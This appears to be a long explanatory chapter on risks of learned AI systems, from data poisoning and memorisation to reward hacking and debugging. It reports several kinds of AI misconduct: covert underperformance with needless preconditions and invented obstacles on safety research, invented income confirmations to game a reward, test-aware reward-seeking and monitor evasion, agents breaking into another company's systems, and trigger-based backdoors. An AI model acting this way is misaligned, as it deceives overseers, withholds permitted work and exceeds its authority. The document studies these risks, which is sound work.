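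Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues also found that the number mattered when they fine-tuned models to follow harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Further training on clean data weakened a backdoor, but slowly. The largest model they tested is far smaller than today's leading models, so 250 documents may not be enough to poison those. More complicated behaviour may also be harder to plant.

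Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can strengthen the poison's effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model, instructed to answer in German, had generated the lists in response to requests that all mentioned a particular name. None of the lists contained a German word. A model trained only on these examples never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 similar lists generated without the name or the instruction, the model answered in German for 72.0% of questions that mentioned the name and for none that didn't.

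The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. After training on poisoned data alone, the classifier mislabelled 9.8% of digits carrying a trigger patch. Adding clean examples to the training data raised that to 60.5%. In another test, the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, again only when the trigger was present.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression, which the bank's data can illustrate. Suppose that in a small dataset, every borrower who defaulted came from the same branch and had also paid late. A regression on this data can't separate the effects of the two, and it may put most of the weight on the branch. If analysts then add borrowers from that branch who never paid late and always repaid, the branch no longer explains the defaults, and the weight moves to late payment. In the poisoned lists, the kind of task corresponds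 to the branch, and the name corresponds to late payment.

The two studies conflict less than they first seem to. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poison was strong enough to work alone, so extra clean data added little to its effect. Clarke and colleagues used weaker poison, which needed clean data as a contrast. Their evidence comes from small models and data they built themselves, and entirely unrelated clean data usually had little or no effect. But their result means that testing a supplier's data separately could miss the poison. A bank could train a model on that data alone, find nothing wrong, and later create the backdoor by mixing in its own clean records.

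Other familiar precautions also cover only part of the problem. A digital signature confirms that a file of weights is the one the supplier released, but does not verify the data used to train the model. Security teams share signs of known attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, conclude that AI systems require new kinds of signs, and ways to measure how closely a suspicious model or dataset resembles a known bad one. If the bank identifies the poisoned records, the surest repair is to remove them and train again from a clean starting point.

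### Records that stay in the weights

A model can leak data that it memorised during training. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training raises the probability it gives to each token that came next in the training data. For most sentences, the model can improve its predictions by learning general patterns of grammar and meaning. An account number follows no pattern, so the model can predict it well only by storing it in some form. Text that appears many times in the data is also easy to memorise.

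An attacker can recover memorized text by supplying the words that came before it and letting the model continue. If the model gives each of the next 50 tokens a probability of 98%, it has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of reproducing the whole passage, and ten attempts will almost certainly produce it at least once. If each token had a probability of 30%, which is fairly high for a sentence that was not in the training data, the chance of an exact match would be less than one in 10²⁶. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, unless it is a standard phrase or a predictable list.

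Cooper and colleagues used this calculation in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability of the exact next 50. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would produce the exact continuation at least half the time. That requires an average probability of nearly 99% for each token. A famous book is widely copied and quoted online, so the result doesn't mean that a loan file that appears once is equally exposed.

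The older counterpart of leakage through memorisation is a data leak in which someone gets into a database or finds a forgotten backup. The owner of a database can control who reads each record and search the backups for copies, but a model has no separate record to restrict access to. Foundjem and colleagues found that leakage through memorisation was missing from MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

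Deleting the database record doesn't remove what the model has learned from it, because the weights are stored separately and don't change when the database does. During training, each record slightly changed many weights, and other records then changed the same weights again. There is no list of which part of each weight came from which applicant. The bank's three-number regression also continues to reflect a deleted loan until the bank refits it. But three numbers are too few to store thousands of loan files, while a model with billions of parameters has room for a good deal of text.

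The reliable way to remove a record is to retrain the model without it, which is easy for the regression but extremely expensive for a large language model. Developers can instead try unlearning, which means training the model further so that it no longer produces the unwanted text, but the model may still retain the information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports that models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored the weights with less precision, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%, because unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of it.

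Prevention works better. The bank can remove names and account numbers before training, delete duplicates, and plant invented records to see whether the model later repeats them. It can also use differential privacy, which limits each record's influence and adds noise during training, but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Or it can keep loan files in a database that the model consults, where they can still be deleted.

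### Evidence that a learned component is safe

Regulators usually want more than good test results for software whose failure can kill people. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in airliners, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and all code back to a requirement. They must also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

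The bank's hand-written rule shows why this is good evidence. It has two conditions, and three test applicants are enough to satisfy the standard's strictest measure. One earns 4,000 euros and has one late payment, one earns too little, and one has paid late too often. If the program treats all three correctly, it has passed tests that exercise all of its logic, and a few more tests at the exact limits would catch a misplaced threshold.

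The program that runs a neural network mainly multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function, in the same way for every layer. A single loan application can exercise nearly all of that code, so a tester can reach almost complete code coverage while knowing the result for only one applicant. A backdoored model would get the same coverage figure because it runs on the same code. Counting how many nodes the tests activate is only slightly better, because mistakes depend on combinations of nodes, and there are far too many combinations to test.

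Tracing fails for a similar reason. An engineer can identify the lines of code that meet the requirement to read a camera image, but not the weights that meet the requirement to recognise a pedestrian at dusk. Both methods remain useful for the software around the network, where a faulty multiplication routine could ruin every prediction.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning applications that assist or work with people sets out what the agency expects of developers, an approach it calls learning assurance. Developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the component will work, such as the range of light, weather and runway types for a camera that finds runways. They must then show that the data cover those conditions, record where the data came from, and keep the final test data separate from the training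 data. They must also estimate how well performance will carry over to new cases, test the component's stability when inputs vary, and repeat the checks on the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. In operation, the system must monitor whether it is still within its domain. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

Car safety standards have changed in a similar way. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A camera system that mistakes a white lorry for the sky may not be malfunctioning in that sense, so ISO 21448 added hazards from functions that work as designed but aren't good enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both ideas to AI. Manufacturers following it set safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data from collection onwards, analyse its likely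 errors, and monitor it after release. They must also use the evidence to make a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

These requirements address distribution shift most directly, but a monitor that checks inputs one at a time would have missed the change in the bank's payslips because each payslip looked normal. The requirements are weaker against poisoning. Records of where data came from help an investigator, but Clarke and colleagues' findings mean that checking each dataset separately isn't enough.

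Whatever standard applies, statistical testing also needs an impractical number of tests to show that failures are extremely rare. If a component passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, drawn from the same conditions as real use. For failures that could destroy an airliner, regulators expect a rate of around one in a billion flight hours, and showing that would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure.

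Engineers can do without that evidence for the network if something simpler checks its output before it reaches the controls. In the arrangement that ASTM International's standard F3269 describes for aircraft, a monitor checks the output of a complex component and switches to a simpler backup if the aircraft approaches a safety limit. Engineers can write the monitor by hand, so requirements tracing and code coverage still work for it. This works for limits on altitude or speed, but not for detecting pedestrians in a car's camera images, because nobody can write that check by hand.

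## Goals and behaviour that training produces without anyone specifying them

Training can go wrong even when nobody has tampered with the data and the model is used on the same kinds of cases it was trained on. Developers often refine a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader is usually a program, and it can score only what it can measure, which may not be what the developers want.

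### A rising score and worse decisions

Suppose the bank trains its loan agent in this way to make correct decisions. Seeing which loans default would take years, so the bank gives the agent one point for each file that is complete by the end of the day. Each file needs a confirmed income. If the agent writes to the employer, 70% of files are complete in time and 95% of the eventual decisions are correct. If it enters "income confirmed" without asking anyone, every file is complete in time but only 80% of the decisions are correct. At first, the agent invents a confirmation in 10% of files.

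Assume for simplicity that each round of training multiplies each behaviour's share by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After one round, invented confirmations make up 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.7), or 13.7%, of files.

| Rounds of training | Invented confirmations | Average reward | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.73 | 93.5% |
| 5 | 40% | 0.82 | 89.0% |
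| 10 | 80% | 0.94 | 83.0% |
| 15 | 96% | 0.99 | 80.6% |

Anyone at the bank who watched only the reward would see steady improvement, even though the agent now gets about one decision in five wrong, up from one in 15. This is specification gaming, which Dario Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* under the name reward hacking. One of their examples was a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it switches off its vision.

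The bank can fix this reward by having staff check one file in ten at random and deduct four points for each invented confirmation they find. Inventing one then earns 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6 points on average, less than the 0.7 for writing to the employer. But if staff check only loans above 10,000 euros, the agent can earn the most by writing to employers about large loans and inventing confirmations for small ones.

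### When the reward is right

A model can also learn the wrong goal when nothing is wrong with the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known video game agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. It kept running right when the developers moved the coin.

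Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the first general account of this problem in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguished the objective developers use to train a model from the objective the trained model may itself pursue. The two can produce the same actions throughout training but different actions afterwards. In the extreme case, which they called deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training because doing so protects some other goal.

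An agent that learns the wrong goal resembles an image classifier that learns a shortcut, but the classifier only gives a wrong label, while the agent can competently pursue its goal through many steps. Researchers still can't reliably predict which goal an agent will carry into a new situation. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents from more than 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and they point to salient features as one influence on how the agents behaved.

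One possible unintended goal for a language model is the reward itself. Redwood Research describes training as a process that selects patterns of thought by their consequences. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from another model. The agent could earn that reward whether its goal is to write good code, to make the tests pass, or to get the score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other possible goals, such as being deployed, whatever the reward.

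A model may also behave differently when it infers that someone is evaluating it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude in the worst environments they could find, many with flaws that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks. It refused harmful requests unrelated to grading, such as requests for help with a terrorist plot, as reliably as the ordinary version did. But it complied if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

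In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues found a broader effect when they trained a model to write insecure code and it began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Nobody yet has a good explanation of what determines whether the effects of bad training stay within one kind of task or spread to everything a model does.

A developer needs different evidence for each of these problems. Comparing the reward with real outcomes will expose specification gaming. An unintended goal shows up only in cases where it and the intended goal lead to different actions, so a tester has to construct such cases. If the model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, those cases can mislead unless the tester makes them look like ordinary use.

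### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI built a test of this sort for reward-seeking, which they define as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred a certain style of Python code and that users preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies then write code in different styles, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

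The researchers learned from early trials that they needed two opposing parties, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a style may infer that users like it too and adopt it to please them.

To validate the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model, which had learned its role less well than the other two. That is plausible, but the method is still less firmly validated for users than for the other parties.

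They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. The results changed much less between versions when the documents instead described conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws.

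Code style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often each version broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
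|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the right-hand column, the late version looks more honest than the early one. A tester who saw only those results would conclude that further training had made the model safer. The results were similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

Later versions might instead absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason at greater length. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and found that none accounted adequately for the change. Their results apply to versions of o3 without safety training and to tasks like the ones they used, so they don't give a rate for any released product. The effect varies between models. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points, while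 similar training raised it only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

### Why traits spread

Reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that the grader never checks. Suppose every loan file with an invented confirmation has a confidently worded summary, and 20% of the other files do too. Over the 15 rounds in the earlier table, the share of confident summaries would rise from 28% to 97%, although the bank's grader never reads them.

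Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this trait hitchhiking and describe it with an equation:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

- s is the trait score of one output, for example 1 if a file contains an invented confirmation and 0 if it doesn't.
- ω is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before.
- Cov(ω, s) is the covariance of the two, which is positive if outputs with the trait are becoming more likely.
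- Δs is the change in the score of the same output, and E is the average over outputs before the step. This term is zero for any trait that people can read from the text, because the text of a given output doesn't change.

In the first round of the bank's training, ω is 1 / 0.73, or 1.37, for files with invented confirmations and 0.7 / 0.73, or 0.96, for the rest. The covariance is 0.037, which matches the rise from 10% to 13.7%. Biologists know this relation as the Price equation, published in 1970, which describes how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next.

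Soubki and colleagues first tested it on an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the answers, and the researchers varied how common an unrelated trait was among the good ones. The trait spread when its correlation with quality was positive and declined when the correlation was negative, but it couldn't spread if no answer had it to begin with.

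They then gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from a user, and rewarded only correct answers. The share of correct hints varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. When at least half of the training hints were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the test. This is a simple form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was sycophantic.

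Copying the hint helped to produce the reward, so it isn't quite pure hitchhiking. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time and the hint is right half the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic gets more reward by copying. The confident summaries, by contrast, did nothing to complete a loan file. The equation also requires the model's probabilities from after the training step, so it can only account for a change once it has happened.

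The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does attempt a forecast. It starts from the model as it stands after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train it on example answers, and combines how common a behaviour is with how much the reward favours it:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that contain the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage in reward, κη is a constant for the training method, and Δθ is how much one batch strengthens the behaviour. If two behaviours have the same advantage, a batch strengthens one that appears in 1% of attempts a tenth as much as one that appears in 10%. Across the report's 318 training runs, prevalence and advantage together predicted gains in reward better than prevalence alone. So a developer who measures only how rare a bad behaviour is before reinforcement learning may underestimate how common it will become.

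Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common. Researchers had mostly argued about these pressures in words. One such argument is about reward-seeking, which Højmark and colleagues expect to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards earns a high score in many environments. Any kind of task can reinforce this behaviour, while a narrower habit gets reinforcement only from the kind of task it helps with.

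This is a problem for developers, who usually correct a model that has learned the wrong thing by adding more varied training cases. Moving the coin around in training corrects the agent that runs right, because running right no longer reliably earns reward. Højmark and colleagues doubt that varied cases will correct reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each new grader rewards will score well in the new cases too.

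### Worse work on safety research

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which describes a behaviour in GPT-6 Astra that the company had not intended and could not fully explain. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, staff noticed in August that Astra was adding unnecessary preconditions to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model.

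OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks from technically identical code, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

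Refusals accounted for only a small part of the gap. It shrank from 6 points to 5 when OpenAI left out explicit refusals, and to 4.7 when it also left out attempts in which Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to hold back help. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every attempt whose reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt. This links the gap to ethical doubt but doesn't prove that doubt caused it, because tasks that provoke doubt may differ in other ways too.

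In everyday use by employees, Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's warning that the true rate may be higher, because most of the gap in the experiment came from attempts in which the reasoning stated no such decision.

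The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found one grader that, in certain tests, scored covertly reduced effort above both an open refusal and finished work. If that grader caused the gap, the behaviour would be ordinary specification gaming. OpenAI also found a fine-tuning dataset that made models more likely to invent permission limits. Subtracting the dataset's effect from Astra's weights removed the gap, but further experiments didn't show that the dataset alone was responsible. OpenAI's simplest explanation is excessive caution, and an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. It found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the written reasoning.

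### What learning adds

Programs that learn nothing can also exploit a bad objective. Suppose a programmer at the bank writes a scheduler that tries every order for the day's debt-collection calls and keeps the one that closes the most cases. It will put off the difficult cases every day, because they take longest. Evolutionary programs, which repeatedly copy and alter the best candidates, also exploit bad objectives. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed over the ground, and some grew tall and gained speed by falling over. Specification gaming therefore comes from optimisation. By the earlier test it is an amplified risk, since a language model with tools has many more ways to raise its score than a scheduler that can only reorder calls.

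Hand-written software can also recognise a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. But people had written that behaviour deliberately, and investigators could find it in the code.

An engineer can read the scheduler's goal in its program, change it from "most cases closed" to "most money recovered", and know what the scheduler will pursue from then on. The bank can also read the code of its agent's grader, but that code contains only what the bank rewarded, and the agent may have learned to pursue something else. Whatever it learned is in the weights, where nobody can look it up. Unintended goals of this kind and test-dependent behaviour that nobody wrote are both learning-specific risks.

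Researchers can sometimes find traces of a goal if they know what to look for. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5% of the sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, interfering with the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour. These methods can detect a concept researchers already suspect, but they don't produce a list of a model's goals.

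### Whether safety belongs to the model

Many software engineers would call both agents' behaviour a requirements error, which is a good description of the loan agent's case but a poor one of the coin-collecting agent's. The bank asked for complete files and got them, so it should have asked for something else, and random checks would fix the problem. The coin-collecting agent's developers, however, rewarded exactly what they wanted.

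Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an output does harm usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A persuasive email may be marketing or phishing, and the malicious part is often a link someone adds later. They conclude that most defences belong in the surrounding system, for example in email scanners. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they add that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

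Others expect capable agents to pursue unintended goals whatever system they run in. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, thezvi objected in *AI #178* that OpenAI was treating the incident largely as a problem of infrastructure and safeguards. On this view, the models will attempt anything that completes the task, and a stronger sandbox doesn't change that. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, also by thezvi, accepts monitoring as an extra layer but not as a lasting solution, because the models are getting better at evading it. OpenAI's own documentation gives this some support. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, and shows more signs of recognising evaluations.

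The two sides disagree mainly about whether trials in minor jobs will expose a dangerous tendency in time. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about agents that are clumsy or too literal. The o3 results are a problem for their argument, because a model that seeks reward can do well in a trial precisely because it is a trial. Tests have also missed failures in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, then did further alignment work on the model, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control.

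Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for misuse, where the same output can be harmless or harmful, and weaker for a tendency that a model shows in every system that uses it. The stalled project at OpenAI began to make progress when the researcher replaced Astra, which suggests that the model was the problem. How much harm such a tendency does still depends on the system. The loan agent could do less damage without permission to pay out money, but it would keep inventing confirmations until the bank retrained or replaced the model.

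## Telling ordinary software and hardware faults from model failures

Switching models, as the OpenAI researcher with the stalled project did, is a quick way to check whether the model is the problem. But another model often runs on different servers with different settings, so the switch may change several things at once. To find the cause, a team has to change one thing at a time.

Suppose the bank's loan agent prepared 90% of files correctly in spring, and in June the staff complain that it has become careless. The model's weights, the prompts and tools around it, or the loan applications may have changed. The fault may also be in the hardware or in the serving software, which loads the weights, sends each request to a machine and picks the output tokens. A credit officer can't tell these causes apart, because any of them can produce a fluent report with a mistake in it.

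### Changing one thing at a time

The following procedure is ordinary fault-finding adapted to a system with learned weights. It is not a published standard.

1. Keep the weights and vary everything that runs them. The team sends the same files to the same weights on an older build of the serving software, and then on another type of chip. If the mistakes disappear, the fault is in the software or hardware that the team replaced.
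2. Keep the software and hardware and swap the model version. If the mistakes disappear when the old weights return, training probably introduced them.
3. Replay logged inputs. The team sends the spring files through the June system. If the agent handles them as well as it did in spring, the system is probably sound and the applications have changed, which is distribution shift. If it does worse, something in the system has changed.
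4. Inspect changes to the data and the reward. This applies if the new weights are at fault. The team lists what changed in training between the two versions and, if it can afford to, retrains without one change at a time.

Sometimes restoring either the old weights or the old software fixes the problem. In that case, neither is defective alone, but the two are incompatible. This may happen when a prompt written for the old model is used with a new one.

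The logs have to include the applicant's documents, the prompt, the settings and whatever the tools returned. The tool results are needed because a credit agency's database will have changed by the time the bank reruns a case. A bank that rents its model can often request a dated version, but this usually keeps only the weights constant, and the supplier can still change the servers. If two cloud companies offer the same version, the bank can send its files to both, which is a rough way to test different software and hardware with the same weights.

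### How chance misleads a tester

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. The same file can therefore get a good report on one run and a bad one on the next, although nothing has changed.

Suppose the team tests two builds on 100 files each, and both have a true accuracy of 90%. Each score will typically be off by 3 percentage points, since √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, and the difference between the scores by about 4. Two equally good builds will differ by more than 8 points in roughly one comparison in 20, so a fall from 90% to 84% is weak evidence of a fault. The team needs about 1,800 files for each build to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 3 points, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Testing both builds on the same files usually lowers that number, because a hard file is then hard for both.

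Rare faults are even easier to miss. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, 100 tests have a 45% chance of missing it. About 375 tests will probably include at least one affected request, but the average score will barely change. It is better for the team to search for a specific symptom, such as a word in the wrong alphabet.

Testers often reduce randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable token every time. This can hide a fault in the code that picks tokens at random. It also doesn't guarantee identical output, because servers process requests in batches and the size of a batch can affect rounding. A cleaner test gives two builds of the software the same text and compares their probabilities for the next token. If the weights are the same and the probabilities differ by more than rounding can explain, the software or hardware is at fault.

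### Three bugs that looked like a worse model

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers. The company couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the worse answers to three overlapping bugs in the company's infrastructure.

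| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing error sends 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers |
| 25 August | A wrong setting on some servers begins to corrupt output |
| 26 August | New code for choosing tokens sets off a hidden compiler bug |
| 29 August | A routine change in load balancing sends more requests to the wrong servers |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
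| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the wrong setting |
| 4 September | It corrects the routing and withdraws the new token code for Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | It withdraws the token code for Claude Opus 3 |

The routing error sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. The router tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The wrong setting had a more visible effect, occasionally giving a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer.

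The compiler bug came from inconsistent rounding. Claude's token probabilities were in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates the code for Google's TPU chips, converted some steps to 32 bits. Probabilities of 0.4004 and 0.4012 round to the same number in this 16-bit format but remain different in 32 bits. Parts of the program could therefore get different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Engineers had worked around one form of this bug in December 2024. In August they replaced the workaround with what they believed was a proper fix, which exposed a second bug that the workaround had hidden. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

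This bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran beforehand or whether a debugging tool was on. The same prompt might succeed once and fail the next time. The bug was in ordinary code, although a fault that testers can measure only as a failure rate is often in a learned component.

Anthropic's pre-release checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial on a small group of servers or users. The benchmarks didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Because each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

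Users' reports of specific symptoms helped engineers isolate the bugs. They wrote a small program that reproduced the shortcut's failure on TPUs, and the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. This hardware test ruled out the weights as the cause. The differences between suppliers were also evidence against a fault in the weights. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two bugs didn't affect those platforms. A customer who had sent the same files through Amazon might have found the model as good as before.

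This is Anthropic's own account. The company confirmed the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5 but could never reproduce it in Sonnet 4, where it withdrew the code as a precaution.

### An update that worked as trained

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users, encourage their anger and endorse impulsive decisions, although OpenAI's servers were working properly. The company started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

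OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.8, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the frank answer. If ratings make up 30% of the reward, the frank answer gets 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79 and the flattering one gets 0.83, so training now favours flattery. An engineer inspecting the code would find that it combined the two signals correctly.

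The update passed OpenAI's tests before release, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. Anthropic's benchmarks had also missed a problem that users correctly complained about, but in OpenAI's case the users' approval was part of the problem.

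The rollback's success suggests that the new weights caused the flattery, since the older ones gave more balanced answers in the same product. The prompt change helped considerably although nobody had traced the flattery to the old prompt, which shows that a fix can work without identifying the cause. OpenAI is more tentative about which training change was responsible. It calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the ratings, which would have been the most direct test.

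### Faults in the product around the model

A system can also get worse when neither the weights nor the servers have changed. In spring 2026, Claude Code's users complained again, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes to the product. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. On 26 March it released code meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug made the code delete it again at every later turn, so the agent kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It had reversed or repaired all three changes by 20 April.

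Anthropic could rule out its servers quickly, because developers who accessed the models directly had no such trouble. The deletion bug was harder to find. It had passed code reviews and automated tests, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most sessions on the engineers' own machines. Many employees were also using a different build from the public one. InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Her audit documented this change, but explaining it required access to the product's code.

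The word limit has features of both an ordinary software fault and a model failure. A person wrote it, and deleting that one sentence fixed the problem, as with an ordinary configuration error. But nobody could have worked out its effect by reading it, and weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Engineers discovered the damage by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The word limit is best described as an amplified risk, because careless settings are an old problem and learning made the effect of this one harder to foresee.

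An investigation may also find no main cause. OpenAI looked into complaints about its programming agent in October 2025, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a search that followed much of the procedure above. The team moved all employees to the setup that customers used and removed more than 60 optional switches from the software. It then tested each type of hardware, successive versions of the program and two months of prompt changes. Some older hardware did slightly worse, so the team retired it. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, answers had switched language mid-sentence because of a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose. The team also compared the exact tokens sent to the model over several months and found two harmless extra line breaks.

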